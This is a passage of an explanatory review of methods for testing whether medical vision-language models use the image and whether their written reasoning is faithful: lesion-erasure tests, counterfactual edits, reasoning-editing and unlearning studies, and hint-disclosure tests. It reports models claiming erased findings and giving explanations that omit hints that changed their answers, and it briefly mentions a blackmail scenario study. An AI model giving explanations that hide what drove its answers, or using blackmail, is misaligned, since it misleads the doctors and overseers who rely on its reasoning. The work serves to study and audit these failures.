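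The control edit doesn't rule out the possibility that a model responds to the location of the edit. An erasure always falls where the lesion was, so a model could learn that an edit there means "absent". To test this, Gurram left the lesion intact and filled in a ring of tissue around it. The ring had the same area as the erased patch and started 2 pixels outside the lesion's edge.

An early version of Gurram's own model passed this test. Of the lesions it had found in the original images, it reported 86.7% as absent after erasure, 7.7% after the ring edit and 4.2% after the distant edit. The figure was 7.0% when Gurram put the lesion's pixels back into the erased image, and 19.6% when only half the lesion was erased. The model's answers therefore depended on the lesion, at least when the images were edited with the program used in training. With an unfamiliar editing program, it reported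 20.3% as absent after the ring edit, mostly on chest X-rays. Gurram didn't try the ring edit on commercial models, so the distant edit is the only control for their results.

### The Evidence Sensitivity Gap

In this test, a model can claim the finding, call it absent, refer the case to a doctor, or ask for a better image. Gurram's main measure is

Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG) = *P*(absent or refer | lesion erased) − *P*(absent or refer | control edit)

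The early version of Gurram's model answered "absent" or "refer" after 88.1% of erasures and 14.6% of control edits on the main test, so its ESG was 0.881 − 0.146 = 0.735. A model that always answers "absent" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the wording model from the earlier example, which always answers "yes", scores 0 − 0 = 0. A model that answers "absent" after 90% of both kinds of edit also scores 0.

The subtraction is necessary because a low rate of false claims can be misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had a false-claim rate of only 5.5% on images with the lesion erased, the lowest in the main comparison. But its answers were correct on only 14.4% of the images that still had their lesion, and its ESG was 0.146.

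### Nine frontier models and a small one

Gurram tested nine frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the end of October 2026. The comparison also included MedScope-4B, the final version of Gurram's own model, which started as a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters and learned from edited images. Here are its results and those of four of the nine:

| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | Claims an erased lesion | Claims a lesion on healthy images | ESG |
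|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

All nine frontier models said that between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased lesions were still present. On chest X-rays, Claude Opus 5.5 had an ESG of −0.05, so it was no more likely to deny a lesion after erasure than after an edit elsewhere. Results changed little when Gurram asked three of the models to be cautious, gave them solved examples, allowed them more reasoning, or made other changes. They still reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of erased lesions as present.

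MedScope-4B leads mainly because it was trained on edited images. The first stage of training gave an average ESG of 0.741 with them and 0.279 without them. Adding enough healthy images instead to match the share of "absent" answers didn't help (0.215), so the improvement didn't come just from more "absent" answers in training.

MedScope-4B also had an advantage in the main test, because the program that edited the test images had made many of its training images. When Gurram remade 125 of the test cases with two programs unfamiliar to the model, its ESG fell from 0.752 to 0.664 and 0.640. Both scores were still higher than those of the three frontier models in this comparison. Gemini 4 Argon came closest, with 0.560 on one of the programs, apparently because it detected that program's smooth patches as edits.

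### Was the lesion really gone?

Gurram concludes that frontier models often answer from the question rather than the image. That conclusion depends on the erased images containing no remaining evidence of the lesion. Two trainee physicians, each with one year of experience, reviewed 128 of the images without knowing which ones Gurram had edited. They couldn't reliably tell edited images from unedited ones, but they still reported the lesion in 54.7% of their readings of erased images.

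The trainees also reported findings in 36% of their readings of healthy images, so some of these reports were probably false alarms. But their answers can be scored like a model's. They failed to report the finding in 45.3% of readings after erasure and 9.4% after the control edit, which gives an ESG of about 0.36 (calculated from the published counts), in the middle of the frontier models' range. The comparison is rough because the trainees read only 32 images of each kind, with a smaller share of colonoscopy pictures than in the full test. Even so, it is hard to argue that a model with an ESG of 0.34 ignores the image when two people looking at similar images scored about the same.

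The models' answers support the same conclusion. The frontier models claimed the finding 82% of the time on 13 erased images in which most trainees still saw it, compared with 26% on 10 images that the readers considered clean. If the wording of the question were the main cause, it should also have produced many false claims on healthy images, but Gemini 4 Argon claimed a lesion on only 9.0% of those. The healthy images come from a different mix of scans and questions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the range of 41.1% to 61.6% probably overstates how often the models answered from the wording alone.

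The colonoscopy results best support Gurram's conclusion. The trainees reported a polyp in 3 of 12 readings of erased images and 2 of 12 readings of healthy ones, so the erasures seem to have worked in those images. Across the full set of 83 erased polyps, the frontier models still reported 45% of them, while MedScope-4B reported 1%. This is a serious failure if the polyps are gone, but the evidence for that comes from six erased images. Gurram reports that a larger study with board-certified specialists is under way.

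MedScope-4B's low rate of false claims doesn't make it safe. On another set of images, it answered "no" for all 48 X-rays that showed a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Its first stage of training had included only four images with this finding, and the answer to most of the questions that named it was "no". Gurram later added patients with and without pneumothorax to every training stage, and the new model found 53 of 100 cases. A model can therefore respond correctly when common lesions are removed and still miss a rare one.

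### Threshold or discrimination

A model can make fewer false claims either by getting better at distinguishing images with a lesion from images without one (better discrimination) or by requiring more evidence for a "yes" answer (a higher threshold). A higher threshold also makes it miss more real lesions.

Gurram tried 12 further changes to the training or the system, and 270 rules for turning the outputs into decisions, but none reliably improved discrimination. For example, a model trained to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones (direct preference optimization) wrongly reported 12.9% of erased lesions as present on new data, compared with 20.0% for a model trained with Gurram's standard recipe. But it was right less often when the lesion was present (48.5% against 58.7%), and its ESG was slightly lower. Another attempt retrained the part of the model that processes images. The resulting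 model was very close to the wording model. It always claimed tumours and denied polyps, whatever the image showed.

Gurram also tested the idea behind CORAL, which rewards a model for changing its answer when the whole image changes. Adding a similar signal didn't improve the ESG significantly. Gurram's model already rejected another patient's image easily, so it learned little about individual lesions from the added signal.

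Decision rules have a mathematical limit. Let *S* be everything that a rule receives from the model, such as its answer and confidence score. Then

ESG ≤ TV(*P*(*S* | lesion erased), *P*(*S* | control edit))

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose a model outputs only "high" or "low" confidence that there is a lesion, and its confidence is low after 60% of erasures and 20% of control edits. The distance is 0.4, so no rule about when to refer a patient can achieve an ESG above 0.4. Referring everyone with low confidence reaches that limit, and referring more people can't exceed it.

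The study as a whole does not show that every apparent improvement was a change of threshold. Many of the changes were tested with only one training run, and some of the uncertainty ranges are wide enough to include a useful gain. The model retrained with pneumothorax patients also had a clearly higher ESG on images from other hospitals, 0.739 against 0.597. Gurram added that result later from a single run, but it suggests that more varied data may help where different training methods did not.

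#### What the probes found

Gurram also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell erased images from ring-edited ones. Each score is the chance of ranking a random erased image above a random ring-edited one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the unfamiliar inpainting program, the best probe scored 0.852 on the early version of Gurram's model, and the model's answers scored 0.824. The answers therefore reflected nearly all the information that this kind of probe could find.

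In the same model before training, probes could still separate the images fairly well (0.831), but erasing the lesion made the model only 2 to 13 percentage points more likely to deny the lesion than the ring edit did. This comparison, which uses just 54 cases, suggests that the original model represented the missing lesion but hardly used that information when it answered, and that training on edited images taught the model to use it.

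After training, the model still missed 20.1% of the lesions in unedited validation images. Gurram takes this as evidence that the remaining problem is perception. The probes tested the language model's activity, not the visual encoder's, so they can't show exactly where the information is lost.

### Editing what the explanation cites

These results all concern the models' answers, and a model that passes these tests could still give a false reason for its answer. Researchers can't distinguish the angle model from the answer-first model by erasing a whole effusion, so they have to edit only the sign that the explanation cites.

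Explanation-driven counterfactual testing (EDCT) chooses its edits in this way. Ding and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, and Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, added a check on the edits and a larger set of questions in September 2026. The current procedure is:

1. The model answers a question about an image, then explains its answer in the same conversation.
2. A language model picks out up to two visual features that the explanation presents as reasons.
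3. An image editor changes those features one after the other.
4. A program checks that enough of the target area has changed and that most of the rest of the image has not. If the edit fails twice, the researchers exclude it.
5. The model answers the original question about each edited image and explains its new answer.
6. A language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the edit.

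In one example, a model identifies a racket by its strings. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, but the model gives the same answer and still cites the strings. This is a failure because the explanation refers to something no longer in the image.

After each edit, the answer scores 1 if it is suitable and 0 if it is not, and the explanation is scored the same way. The Counterfactual Consistency Score multiplies these two scores for each edit and averages the products over all edits. For example, if the answer and explanation are both suitable after the first edit, but only the answer is suitable after the second, the score is (1 × 1 + 1 × 0)/2 = 0.5.

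The answer doesn't always have to change. If a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights shouldn't change the answer, and the new explanation only has to leave them out. This is a sensible way to handle redundant evidence, but it makes the test easier to pass with a false explanation. If someone sharpened the costophrenic angle, the answer-first model could still answer "yes" and now cite the haze, which was its real evidence. It would get full marks, although its original sentence about the angle was false.

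Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, but a pass only as the absence of a detected inconsistency. However, a model that did use the strings might still fail because it misread the edited image.

#### Results on everyday images

The first version tested five models on 120 questions about everyday photographs. Scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores depended heavily on the language model that chose the features and judged the replies. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B in that role lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.674 to 0.555, a drop of about half the gap between the best and worst models.

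The newer version used 300 images with questions about everyday scenes, driving and the positions of objects. Six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the best. Questions about position were the hardest for every model. After the first edit, all six gave suitable answers more often than suitable explanations. Gemma3-27B's rates were 62% for answers and 46% for explanations, so it sometimes corrected its answer but still cited evidence that the edit had removed.

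In a human check of the automatic scoring, two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits that they could both score, and the automatic score matched their shared judgement in 83 of those 88. This shows that the automatic judge applies the rules much as people do, but not that the rules measure what happened inside the model.

None of the images were medical, and the models were not the latest. The method would need stricter checks for medical use. The program in step 4 accepts an edit if less than 30% of the area outside the target has changed. That may be fine for a street scene, but a change of that size could hide a second finding on an X-ray. Gurram's reader study suggests that doctors would also have to check whether the cited sign was gone.

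### Edited images as explanations

An edited image can also be the explanation itself. When a classifier flags a patient's photograph as possible melanoma, a system can produce an edited version that the same classifier labels harmless. A doctor can then compare the two.

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used this approach on five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. A generative model altered images of skin lesions so that a classifier's output changed, and dermatologists described the differences. According to the summary in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), the classifiers used pigment patterns in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of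 the image.

Unlike experts grading a written rationale, the dermatologists here only have to describe how the two images differ. The classifier's output changed, so something that differs between the images must have affected it. But if the new image has darker pigment, smoother skin and a warmer colour, the pair doesn't show which of these changes affected the output. The dermatologists may also miss differences that are subtle or have no clinical name.

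#### How InstructX2X makes its edits

*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) presents InstructX2X, a system that edits chest X-rays according to written instructions, such as adding a small effusion on the left. It was trained on pairs of X-rays taken of the same patient at different times, with instructions derived from recorded changes between them.

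To decide where to edit, InstructX2X compares what it would do with and without the instruction. The places where the two differ form a relevance map *R*. It multiplies this by a mask *M* of the places where radiologists have marked the same finding in other patients:

*G* = *M* × *R*

The result, *G*, is the guidance map. The system edits only where *G* is high enough and leaves the rest of the film unchanged. Eight findings have a mask. For any other finding, *M* covers the whole image.

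Min and colleagues describe the guidance map as inherently interpretable, and it may well show accurately where the editor changed the film. But no diagnostic classifier helps choose the edit, so the map can't show what such a classifier uses. The map also depends partly on where a disease usually appears, because of the mask. To learn about a classifier, researchers would have to run it on both the original and the edited film and compare its outputs.

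InstructX2X is a promising tool for that purpose because it changes little else about the patient. When Min and colleagues used another program to estimate age from the edited films, the estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the patients' recorded ages, close to the 0.89 for real films. The correlation was only 0.48 for RadEdit, the editor that Xiong and colleagues used to verify evidence for heatmaps. A classifier might therefore respond to a RadEdit image partly because the patient looks older or younger. Most of InstructX2X's advantage apparently comes from its training, since the correlation was still 0.82 when edits weren't restricted to certain regions. The paper's conclusion mentions a radiologist assessment, but the paper gives no results from one.

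#### What belongs to the generator

Rahman and colleagues tested how far an audit with generated images can be trusted. They built a skin image generator with seven controls, each for a feature that dermatologists look for in suspected melanoma. Turning up the pigmentation control increased pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, as measured by a separate program, but it increased a different feature, a blue-whitish veil over the lesion, by 7.2. A classifier that responds to this edit could therefore be responding to the veil. About 80% of the generator's standard melanoma and benign images also had an overall colour outside the normal range, which a correction reduced to about 7% to 13%.

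They then trained classifiers to each detect one known feature and checked whether the audit could identify it. The audit failed the first test, partly because the classifier meant to detect the veil relied on other features that tend to occur with it. With better-matched training images, the audit identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers. It also did so for another 12 whose labels came from a second program, although that test covered only three of the four features.

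But classifiers trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses, which had learned nothing real about melanoma, also gave statistically significant responses to the edits. A significant response alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned to use a feature to diagnose melanoma. After the team adjusted for differences in output scale, the classifiers trained on real diagnoses responded about four times as strongly to the pigmentation control as those trained on shuffled ones. They probably use something this control changes, which could be pigment, the veil or both.

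DeGrave and colleagues used a different generator, so this one's faults don't overturn their findings. But the faults do show why a result about colour balance needs a check that the colour change isn't one the generator tends to make anyway.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes avoiding generative models. It argues that with a generated image, it can be hard to tell whether the changes reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's training on what normal images look like, or side effects of the search. Its method always produces the same result for the same input and searches for a nearby image that the classifier assigns to the other class, whether or not it is the most realistic one. This removes one source of doubt about the classifier, but a less realistic image may be harder for a doctor to interpret, and the classifier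 may behave differently on images unlike any real patient's.

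## Editing the model's own reasoning

To test whether the reasoning a model writes before its answer affects that answer, researchers have to edit the reasoning. Editing images can show only whether the answer depends on the patient's data.

### Where the method came from

The method comes from work on text-only models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model with 175 billion parameters reason step by step through multiple-choice questions from eight non-medical datasets. They then interfered with its reasoning in four ways:

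- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They had a language model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the share of the population with at least four is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, it affected the model's answer. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

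Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, and the dots didn't improve it. The effect of cutting the reasoning short varied widely. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. The model answered 82% to 96% of those science questions correctly without reasoning, so it had little need to reason.

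Each of these tests can only rule out one way in which a model's reasoning might be unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues don't claim that the tests show how a model really reaches its answers.

### One question in CoT-Mediate

In 2026, Bhowal, Mahanta, Basu and Pal Chowdhury applied the method to medical vision-language models with a test called CoT-Mediate (CoT stands for chain of thought). The test changes one clinical detail in the model's reasoning and records what the answer should become. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on 1,000 questions each from VQA-RAD. The main results cover the roughly 500 questions per model that have a fixed set of answers, nearly all of them yes-or-no.

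For one image, LLaVA-Med wrote "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question was "Is the heart enlarged?", the test might go like this:

1. The model receives the X-ray and the question, writes that sentence, and answers "yes".
2. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, changes "enlarged" to "normal in size". It classes this as a change of size and records that the edited sentence implies "no".
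3. In a separate request, GPT-4o-mini rewords the original sentence without changing any facts. This version is the paraphrase control.
4. The model receives the X-ray and the question again, together with the edited sentence, and gives a new answer.
5. If the answer is now "no", it has followed the edit. If it is still "yes", it has not.

Bhowal and Mahanta give the edited sentence back to the model in two ways. In re-prompting, they put the sentence in a new prompt after the label "Evidence:" and instruct the model to base its answer only on that text. In prefix-forcing, they repeat the original request and begin the model's reply with the edited sentence, followed by the marker that opens the answer. The model then writes only the answer, as if it had written the edited sentence itself.

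The result is the Mediation Faithfulness Score:

MFS = (answers that move to the value the edit implies) / (eligible questions)

A question is eligible if the edited reasoning implies a different answer from the one the model gives when given its original reasoning in the same way. With prefix-forcing, LLaVA-Med followed the edit on about 352 of 479 eligible questions, for a score of 73.5%.

Requiring the answer to change to a particular value is meant to be a stricter test than requiring any change, but it makes almost no difference for yes-or-no questions, because there is only one other answer.

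### The same edits, two different scores

| Model | Re-prompting | Prefix-forcing | Difference on questions eligible both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% | 39.8 points |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% | 4.9 points |

LLaVA-Med seems to use either little or most of its reasoning, depending on how the text is returned to it. The contrast between the models was similar on the 216 questions that both answered.

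Bhowal and Mahanta argue that prefix-forcing is the better test of mediation because re-prompting only tests whether the model accepts a claim it is given. That seems right, but they also attribute the whole difference to how the text is delivered, and the two prompts differ in other ways. The prefix-forcing prompt tells the model to reason as a radiologist from the image alone, while the re-prompting prompt tells it to answer in one word from the text alone.

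They also call the re-prompting score a lower bound on mediation, but this doesn't hold for every kind of edit. MedGemma followed changes to location, diagnosis and severity more often with re-prompting, though each of these three categories has fewer than 40 questions.

LLaVA-Med didn't follow the requested format. It wrote ordinary prose, and the program extracted the answer and kept the rest as reasoning. The paper doesn't report whether the answer or the reasoning usually came first. If the answer came first, the reasoning couldn't have influenced it, and prefix-forcing would have created a dependence absent from the original reply.

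### Instructions, source labels and a grey image

Paraphrasing the text as a control changed at most 3.3% of either model's answers, regardless of how the text was returned to the model. So the models were responding to the changed clinical detail and not just to new wording.

The other controls apply only to re-prompting. One removes the instruction to rely on the supplied text. For MedGemma, this lowered the share of answers that changed from 55.9% to 46.9%, so about a sixth of the effect came from the instruction. For LLaVA-Med, the share was 36.3% with the instruction and 38.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that LLaVA-Med's answers changed because of the content of the text, not the instruction. But a model that obeyed the instruction would have followed nearly every edit, so LLaVA-Med may be bad at following instructions, which could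 also explain much of its low re-prompting score.

Another control replaces the image with a plain grey one. The share of answers that changed rose by 2.4 points for LLaVA-Med and by 12.4 points for MedGemma, so the real image had sometimes kept MedGemma from following a false statement. The smaller rise probably means that LLaVA-Med relies less on the image, since removing an image that a model hardly uses should make little difference. Bhowal and Mahanta interpret it as a sign that LLaVA-Med relies more on the image. Less reliance would also fit the X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, in which LLaVA-Med gave the same answer whichever X-ray it was shown.

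The last control keeps the edited text identical and changes only the source it names. These are the shares of answers that changed:

| Label on the text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

MedGemma gave slightly less weight to the student than to the senior radiologist. LLaVA-Med treated the two doctors alike but was least likely to follow text described as its own. Bhowal and Mahanta attribute LLaVA-Med's whole 20-point range to the "own text" label and suggest that the model checks its own claims more closely. But naming either doctor also lowered the rate by about 12 points, so closer self-checking isn't needed to explain most of the drop.

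The label also had much less effect than prefix-forcing. LLaVA-Med switched to the implied answer on 16.0% of questions when the prompt described the text as the model's own earlier finding, and on 73.5% when the text was put in the model's reply. Developers therefore can't assume that reminding a model what it "previously found" will affect its answer the way reasoning it has just written would.

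### Which details the answers follow

These are the prefix-forcing scores for each kind of edit, with the number of eligible questions in brackets:

| Edited detail | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 86.0% (285) | 74.3% (171) |
| Size | 72.5% (40) | 63.5% (63) |
| Severity | 66.7% (9) | 50.0% (12) |
| Diagnosis | 65.4% (26) | 56.2% (16) |
| Location | 54.5% (22) | 42.1% (38) |
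| Density | 47.1% (17) | 38.5% (52) |
| Left or right | 17.2% (29) | 47.4% (38) |

LLaVA-Med and MedGemma both followed changes to presence or absence most often. LLaVA-Med followed changes of side least often with both re-prompting and prefix-forcing, and MedGemma did so with re-prompting. With prefix-forcing, however, MedGemma followed changes of side more often than changes of location or density. This contradicts Bhowal and Mahanta's statement that both models followed changes of side least often with either method.

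LLaVA-Med followed the edit on only five of the 29 questions about left and right. The sample is small, but the result matters because mistakes about side can lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body. Vision-language models often have trouble with left and right. *Your other Left!* (2025) reports that the models it tested on medical images relied on general knowledge of anatomy and didn't allow for the convention that puts the patient's right side on the left of the image. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), which tested general-purpose models, 64% to 93% of the wrong answers about left and right or up and down stayed the same when the question was about the other object. A model that repeats its answers in this way might also ignore a change of side in its reasoning.

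Some of the edits may also be flawed. If the question is whether there is a mass, moving the mass from the right lung to the left shouldn't change the answer. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly recorded that the answer should change, a model that correctly answered "yes" again would lose a point.

### Is the reasoning load-bearing?

Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that the models' answers depend on their stated reasoning for most eligible questions, and call this reasoning "load-bearing". This is less impressive than it sounds because the reasoning is short, averaging 10.7 words for LLaVA-Med and 29.5 for MedGemma. In the example above, the edited sentence says the heart is normal in size, which already answers the question, so a model could get it right by repeating what the sentence says, without any reasoning.

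The problem is probably worst for edits that change whether a finding is present, such as changing "there is an effusion" to "there is no effusion". These made up 285 of LLaVA-Med's 479 eligible questions. Without them, the prefix-forcing scores fall to about 55% for LLaVA-Med and 52% for MedGemma (calculated from the published figures).

Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem in their paraphrase test. Their model almost always stated its answer near the end of its reasoning, so they reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest. CoT-Mediate instead gives the model the whole edited text. A harder test would change "blunted" to "sharp" in "the costophrenic angle is blunted", in reasoning that never mentions an effusion.

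#### An unchecked editor

The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini, which made each edit, judged whether it was genuine, and determined what answer it implied, all in one reply. It was prompted to make an edit that would change the answer, which could have biased it towards reporting success. No medical expert checked the results. Bhowal and Mahanta point out that GPT-4o-mini's mistakes should largely cancel out when they compare re-prompting with prefix-forcing, but the mistakes still affect each individual score.

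A rule against trivial edits probably made matters worse. The program asked for another attempt if the edited text had too many words in common with the original:

overlap = (distinct words in both texts) / (distinct words in either text)

The limit on overlap was 0.75. If one word changes in a text of ten different words, nine words are in both texts and eleven are in either, so the overlap is 0.82. An ideal edit would therefore fail, and one that changed more than necessary could pass. After three failures, the program kept the attempt with the least overlap. The average overlap was above the limit for both models, at 0.76 and 0.86.

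The study covers only two small models and one dataset of about 315 images. Many questions share an image, but the uncertainty ranges treat them as independent, so the ranges are probably too narrow.

#### Longer reasoning and harder questions

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of text-only models, reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers edited the reasoning of 14 models on medical questions by shortening it, removing or reordering steps, replacing important words and inserting neutral sentences. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. The researchers call such reasoning decorative, meaning that the answer doesn't depend on it. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which must also misdescribe what the answer does depend on.

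The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The models in the Xu study could continue reasoning after the edit and recover from it, whereas CoT-Mediate makes the model answer immediately. Average accuracy can also hide changed answers, because it stays the same if as many become right as become wrong. The length of the reasoning may matter too. Most of the open models that Xu and colleagues tested wrote about 160 words, so one edit affected a small part of the text. Two models wrote only about 21 words, and editing their reasoning lowered one model's accuracy by 4.1 points, the most of any model, but had almost no effect on the other's.

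The difficulty of the questions also matters. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model, and let it continue from there. The error carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on difficult reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy without the corrupted step fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 57.9%. Difficulty could help explain why LLaVA-Med followed more edits than MedGemma with prefix-forcing, since LLaVA-Med answered 57.2% of yes-or-no questions correctly and MedGemma answered 80.8%, but two models are too few to establish this.

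#### Text the model didn't write

Putting words into a model's reply can overstate how much the model normally uses its reasoning. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text edits with activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged. They copied internal activity from a run in which one reasoning step had a different value into the original run, at the words that stated that step. On artificial lookup puzzles, a small text-only model's answers followed 88.2% of the text edits but only 76.9% of the patches. The gap was largest, about 20 points, on the puzzles with the fewest steps. CoT-Mediate's texts are also short, so its prefix-forcing scores may be too high for the same reason.

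Text inserted into a model's reasoning can also have less effect than similar text the model writes itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied text-only models in a fictional scenario where they could blackmail someone. Inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail had little effect when they were written by people or taken from another context. Sentences with a similar meaning had a much larger effect when the model produced them itself at that point in its reasoning.

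In the heart example, this approach would mean running the model many times on the same X-ray and comparing the answers in replies where it wrote on its own that the heart was normal with the answers in the other replies. CoT-Mediate collected only one reply per question, so it shows how a model reacts to a sentence inserted into its reply, not what it does after writing that sentence itself.

### Reasoning that drives the answer but doesn't describe the image

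If the wording model from the earlier example wrote the same sentence for every film and always derived its answer from that sentence, it would have a perfect Mediation Faithfulness Score, even though its explanation would contain no information about the patient.

Despite its name, the score measures only half of mediation, the link from reasoning to answer. Bhowal and Mahanta say that anyone reading a high-scoring model's reasoning is reading what produced the answer. Even if that is true, a doctor would also need to know that the image produced the reasoning. The team built a step in which another vision-language model checks the reasoning against the image, but left it out of this study.

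Another of their results suggests that MedGemma's reasoning left out some of what its answers depended on. When they gave the model back its own unedited reasoning as evidence and told it to rely only on that, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.8%. The new prompt may have caused some of this drop, but the original answers probably also used information from the image that the reasoning didn't contain.

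A model's reasoning may not reflect the patient's data even when that data is plain text. Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, and one model still reasoned about the acute illness. In 72.9% of such tests across the open models, the reasoning omitted the changed detail and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edits and found that almost all of them left the original answer defensible, so keeping the answer was often reasonable, but it is still wrong to reason about an acute illness when the question is about a chronic one.

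*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the steps that describe an image separately from the steps that draw conclusions, because a model can reach the right answer through a false description, or describe the image correctly and still answer wrongly. Zafar and colleagues propose counting the claims in a model's reasoning that remain when the image is removed.

A fuller test of mediation would combine different images with different reasoning. Suppose film A shows an enlarged heart and film B a normal one, and the model describes each correctly. Researchers could then supply each film with each description:

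| Film | Description | Answer if it comes from the description | Answer if it comes directly from the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | for A | yes | yes |
| A | for B | no | yes |
| B | for A | yes | no |
| B | for B | no | no |

The two rows with mismatched descriptions distinguish between the possibilities. If the model writes the same description for both films, its reasoning does not reflect the difference between them, whatever answers it gives.

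### Making a model unlearn a step

Deleting a fact from the reasoning doesn't remove it from the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore use a parametric test, which works like this:

1. The model answers a question with reasoning and again without it. The test uses only questions for which both answers agree.
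2. A program divides the reasoning into sentences.
3. Extra training makes the important words of one sentence less probable, while a penalty keeps the model's predictions for unrelated sentences close to what they were.
4. The altered model answers the original question directly, with no reasoning in its context.
5. The researchers return to the original model and repeat the process with the next sentence.

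The main part of the training loss, as given in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), is

*L* = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (*p*(new) / *p*(old))^β)

Here *p*(new) and *p*(old) are the probabilities that the altered and original models give to the sentence, and β is a setting. With β = 1, the loss starts at 2 log 2 = 1.39, when the two probabilities are equal, and falls to 0.19 when the new probability is a tenth of the old one.

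Tutek and colleagues count the reasoning as faithful if unlearning even one of its sentences changes the answer. They measure each sentence's effect by how far the probability of the original answer falls, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.35 is an effect of 0.55. To check that unlearning hadn't damaged the model more broadly, they gave the altered models 20 other questions from the same dataset, and about 95% or more of the answers stayed the same.

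They tested four small text-only models on four non-medical datasets. Unlearning changed 22% to 71% of the answers, depending on the model and dataset. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues had done, usually changed fewer. For one Llama model on science questions, unlearning changed 44% of the answers and inserted mistakes changed 18%. For Phi-3 on another dataset, however, inserted mistakes changed 50% and unlearning only 22%. Editing the text and unlearning can therefore each reveal a dependence that the other misses.

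The sentences with the largest effects were often not the ones people found most convincing. The correlation between a sentence's effect and people's ratings of how well it supported the answer was only 0.15.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, because the unlearning may have been incomplete or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound. A changed answer can also mislead if the unlearned sentence states the answer, because unlearning it may directly make that answer less likely. CoT-Mediate has a similar problem with short texts that reveal the answer.

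Medical images would make the test harder to interpret. "A blunted angle means fluid" is general knowledge that a model can store in its weights, but "this patient's heart is enlarged" describes one X-ray. Training a model against the second sentence might stop it from identifying any heart as enlarged. That would change its answer, but it wouldn't show that the sentence had described how the model reached its original answer. Researchers would at least have to check that the altered model still recognised enlarged hearts in other patients.

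## Misleading hints and whether the explanation mentions them

Companies rarely give researchers the access needed to edit the reasoning of their best models. Researchers can instead add a hint to the question, a suggested answer that is often wrong. They then know of at least one possible influence on the model's answer without looking inside the model.

### How the test works

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using general reasoning questions and text-only models. In one version, they put the right answer first in every worked example, which drew the models towards the first option. The usual procedure is:

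1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. It receives the same question with a hint that names a different option.
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. They count how many explanations in those cases give the hint as a reason.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, a hint changes 60 of its answers, and the explanations for 15 of those 60 mention the hint. The disclosure rate is 15/60, or 25%. The 40 questions on which the model kept its answer don't count, because an explanation needn't mention a hint that had no effect.

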